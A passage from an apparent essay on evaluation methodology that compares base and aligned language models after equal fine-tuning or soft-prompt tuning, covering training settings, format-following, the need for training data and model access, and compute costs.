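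The result also depends on how the models are trained. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that fine-tuning with standard settings lowered accuracy for the Qwen 2 models and four other 7-billion-parameter models, so they made the updates for these models ten times smaller. To check that such choices didn't favour the older models, they gave only the newer ones the best of five settings, and the MMLU gap changed by only 1 point. The choice of training data can matter more. When Wang and Heckel trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its MATH500 accuracy varied by over 16 points.

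Soft prompts don't change the weights, so removing the ten vectors leaves the released model exactly as it was. The score still measures the model together with the vectors, which an ordinary user will never type. But the same is true to some degree of every benchmark prompt, including one that gives four solved examples or asks for the answer in a box.

### Knowledge and usefulness

Following a format is a skill that alignment training is partly meant to teach. If a clinic asks for a diagnosis on one line, an aligned model can probably comply right away. A base model might diagnose just as accurately but need several hundred training examples before it answers in that form. After tuning, the two could have the same score, and the comparison would not show the main reason for choosing the aligned model.

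This limits what the tuned gap can show, but it doesn't make the measurement wrong. Erkan and colleagues want to measure knowledge, so for them a difference in format-following is a source of error. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend ordinary tests for judging a model as it will be deployed, and tests after equal fine-tuning for judging what it could achieve.

The amount of tuning a model needs is also informative. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) uses soft prompts to measure how far a model is from a given behaviour, with demonstrations in natural language, chess and pathfinding. A tester could similarly record when each model reaches, for example, 95% format-following. If the aligned model needs 5 steps and the base model needs 60, equal scores at step 80 would mean that the two have similar knowledge but that the base model needs much more tuning before it is ready for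 use.

### Training data and access

Soft-prompt tuning and ordinary fine-tuning both need a suitable training split, which many benchmarks lack. AIME has no official training set, and MMLU's training questions differ a good deal from its test questions. For specialised subjects such as clinical diagnosis, a tester would have to pay experts to write the examples. Reinforcement learning on the test questions avoids this cost because it needs only one labelled example, but it changes the model's weights.

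The tester also needs access to the model's internals, because a text-only interface offers no way to insert vectors or calculate how to adjust them. *Efficient Prompting Methods for Large Language Models* (2024) attributes a relative stagnation in soft prompt research to closed models. This requirement rules out few otherwise possible comparisons between base and aligned models, because developers who keep an aligned model's weights private rarely let outsiders use its base version.

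Fine-tuning takes far more computing than training a soft prompt. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of Nvidia H100 time to fine-tune their models, 25 times as much as they used to test them. Training a soft prompt for a small model takes minutes, so a tester can train several from different random starting values and report how much the scores vary. This repetition would be necessary for a gap as small as Gemma 3's 1.7 points on MMLU, because the scores from two soft prompts trained on the same data could easily differ by a point.
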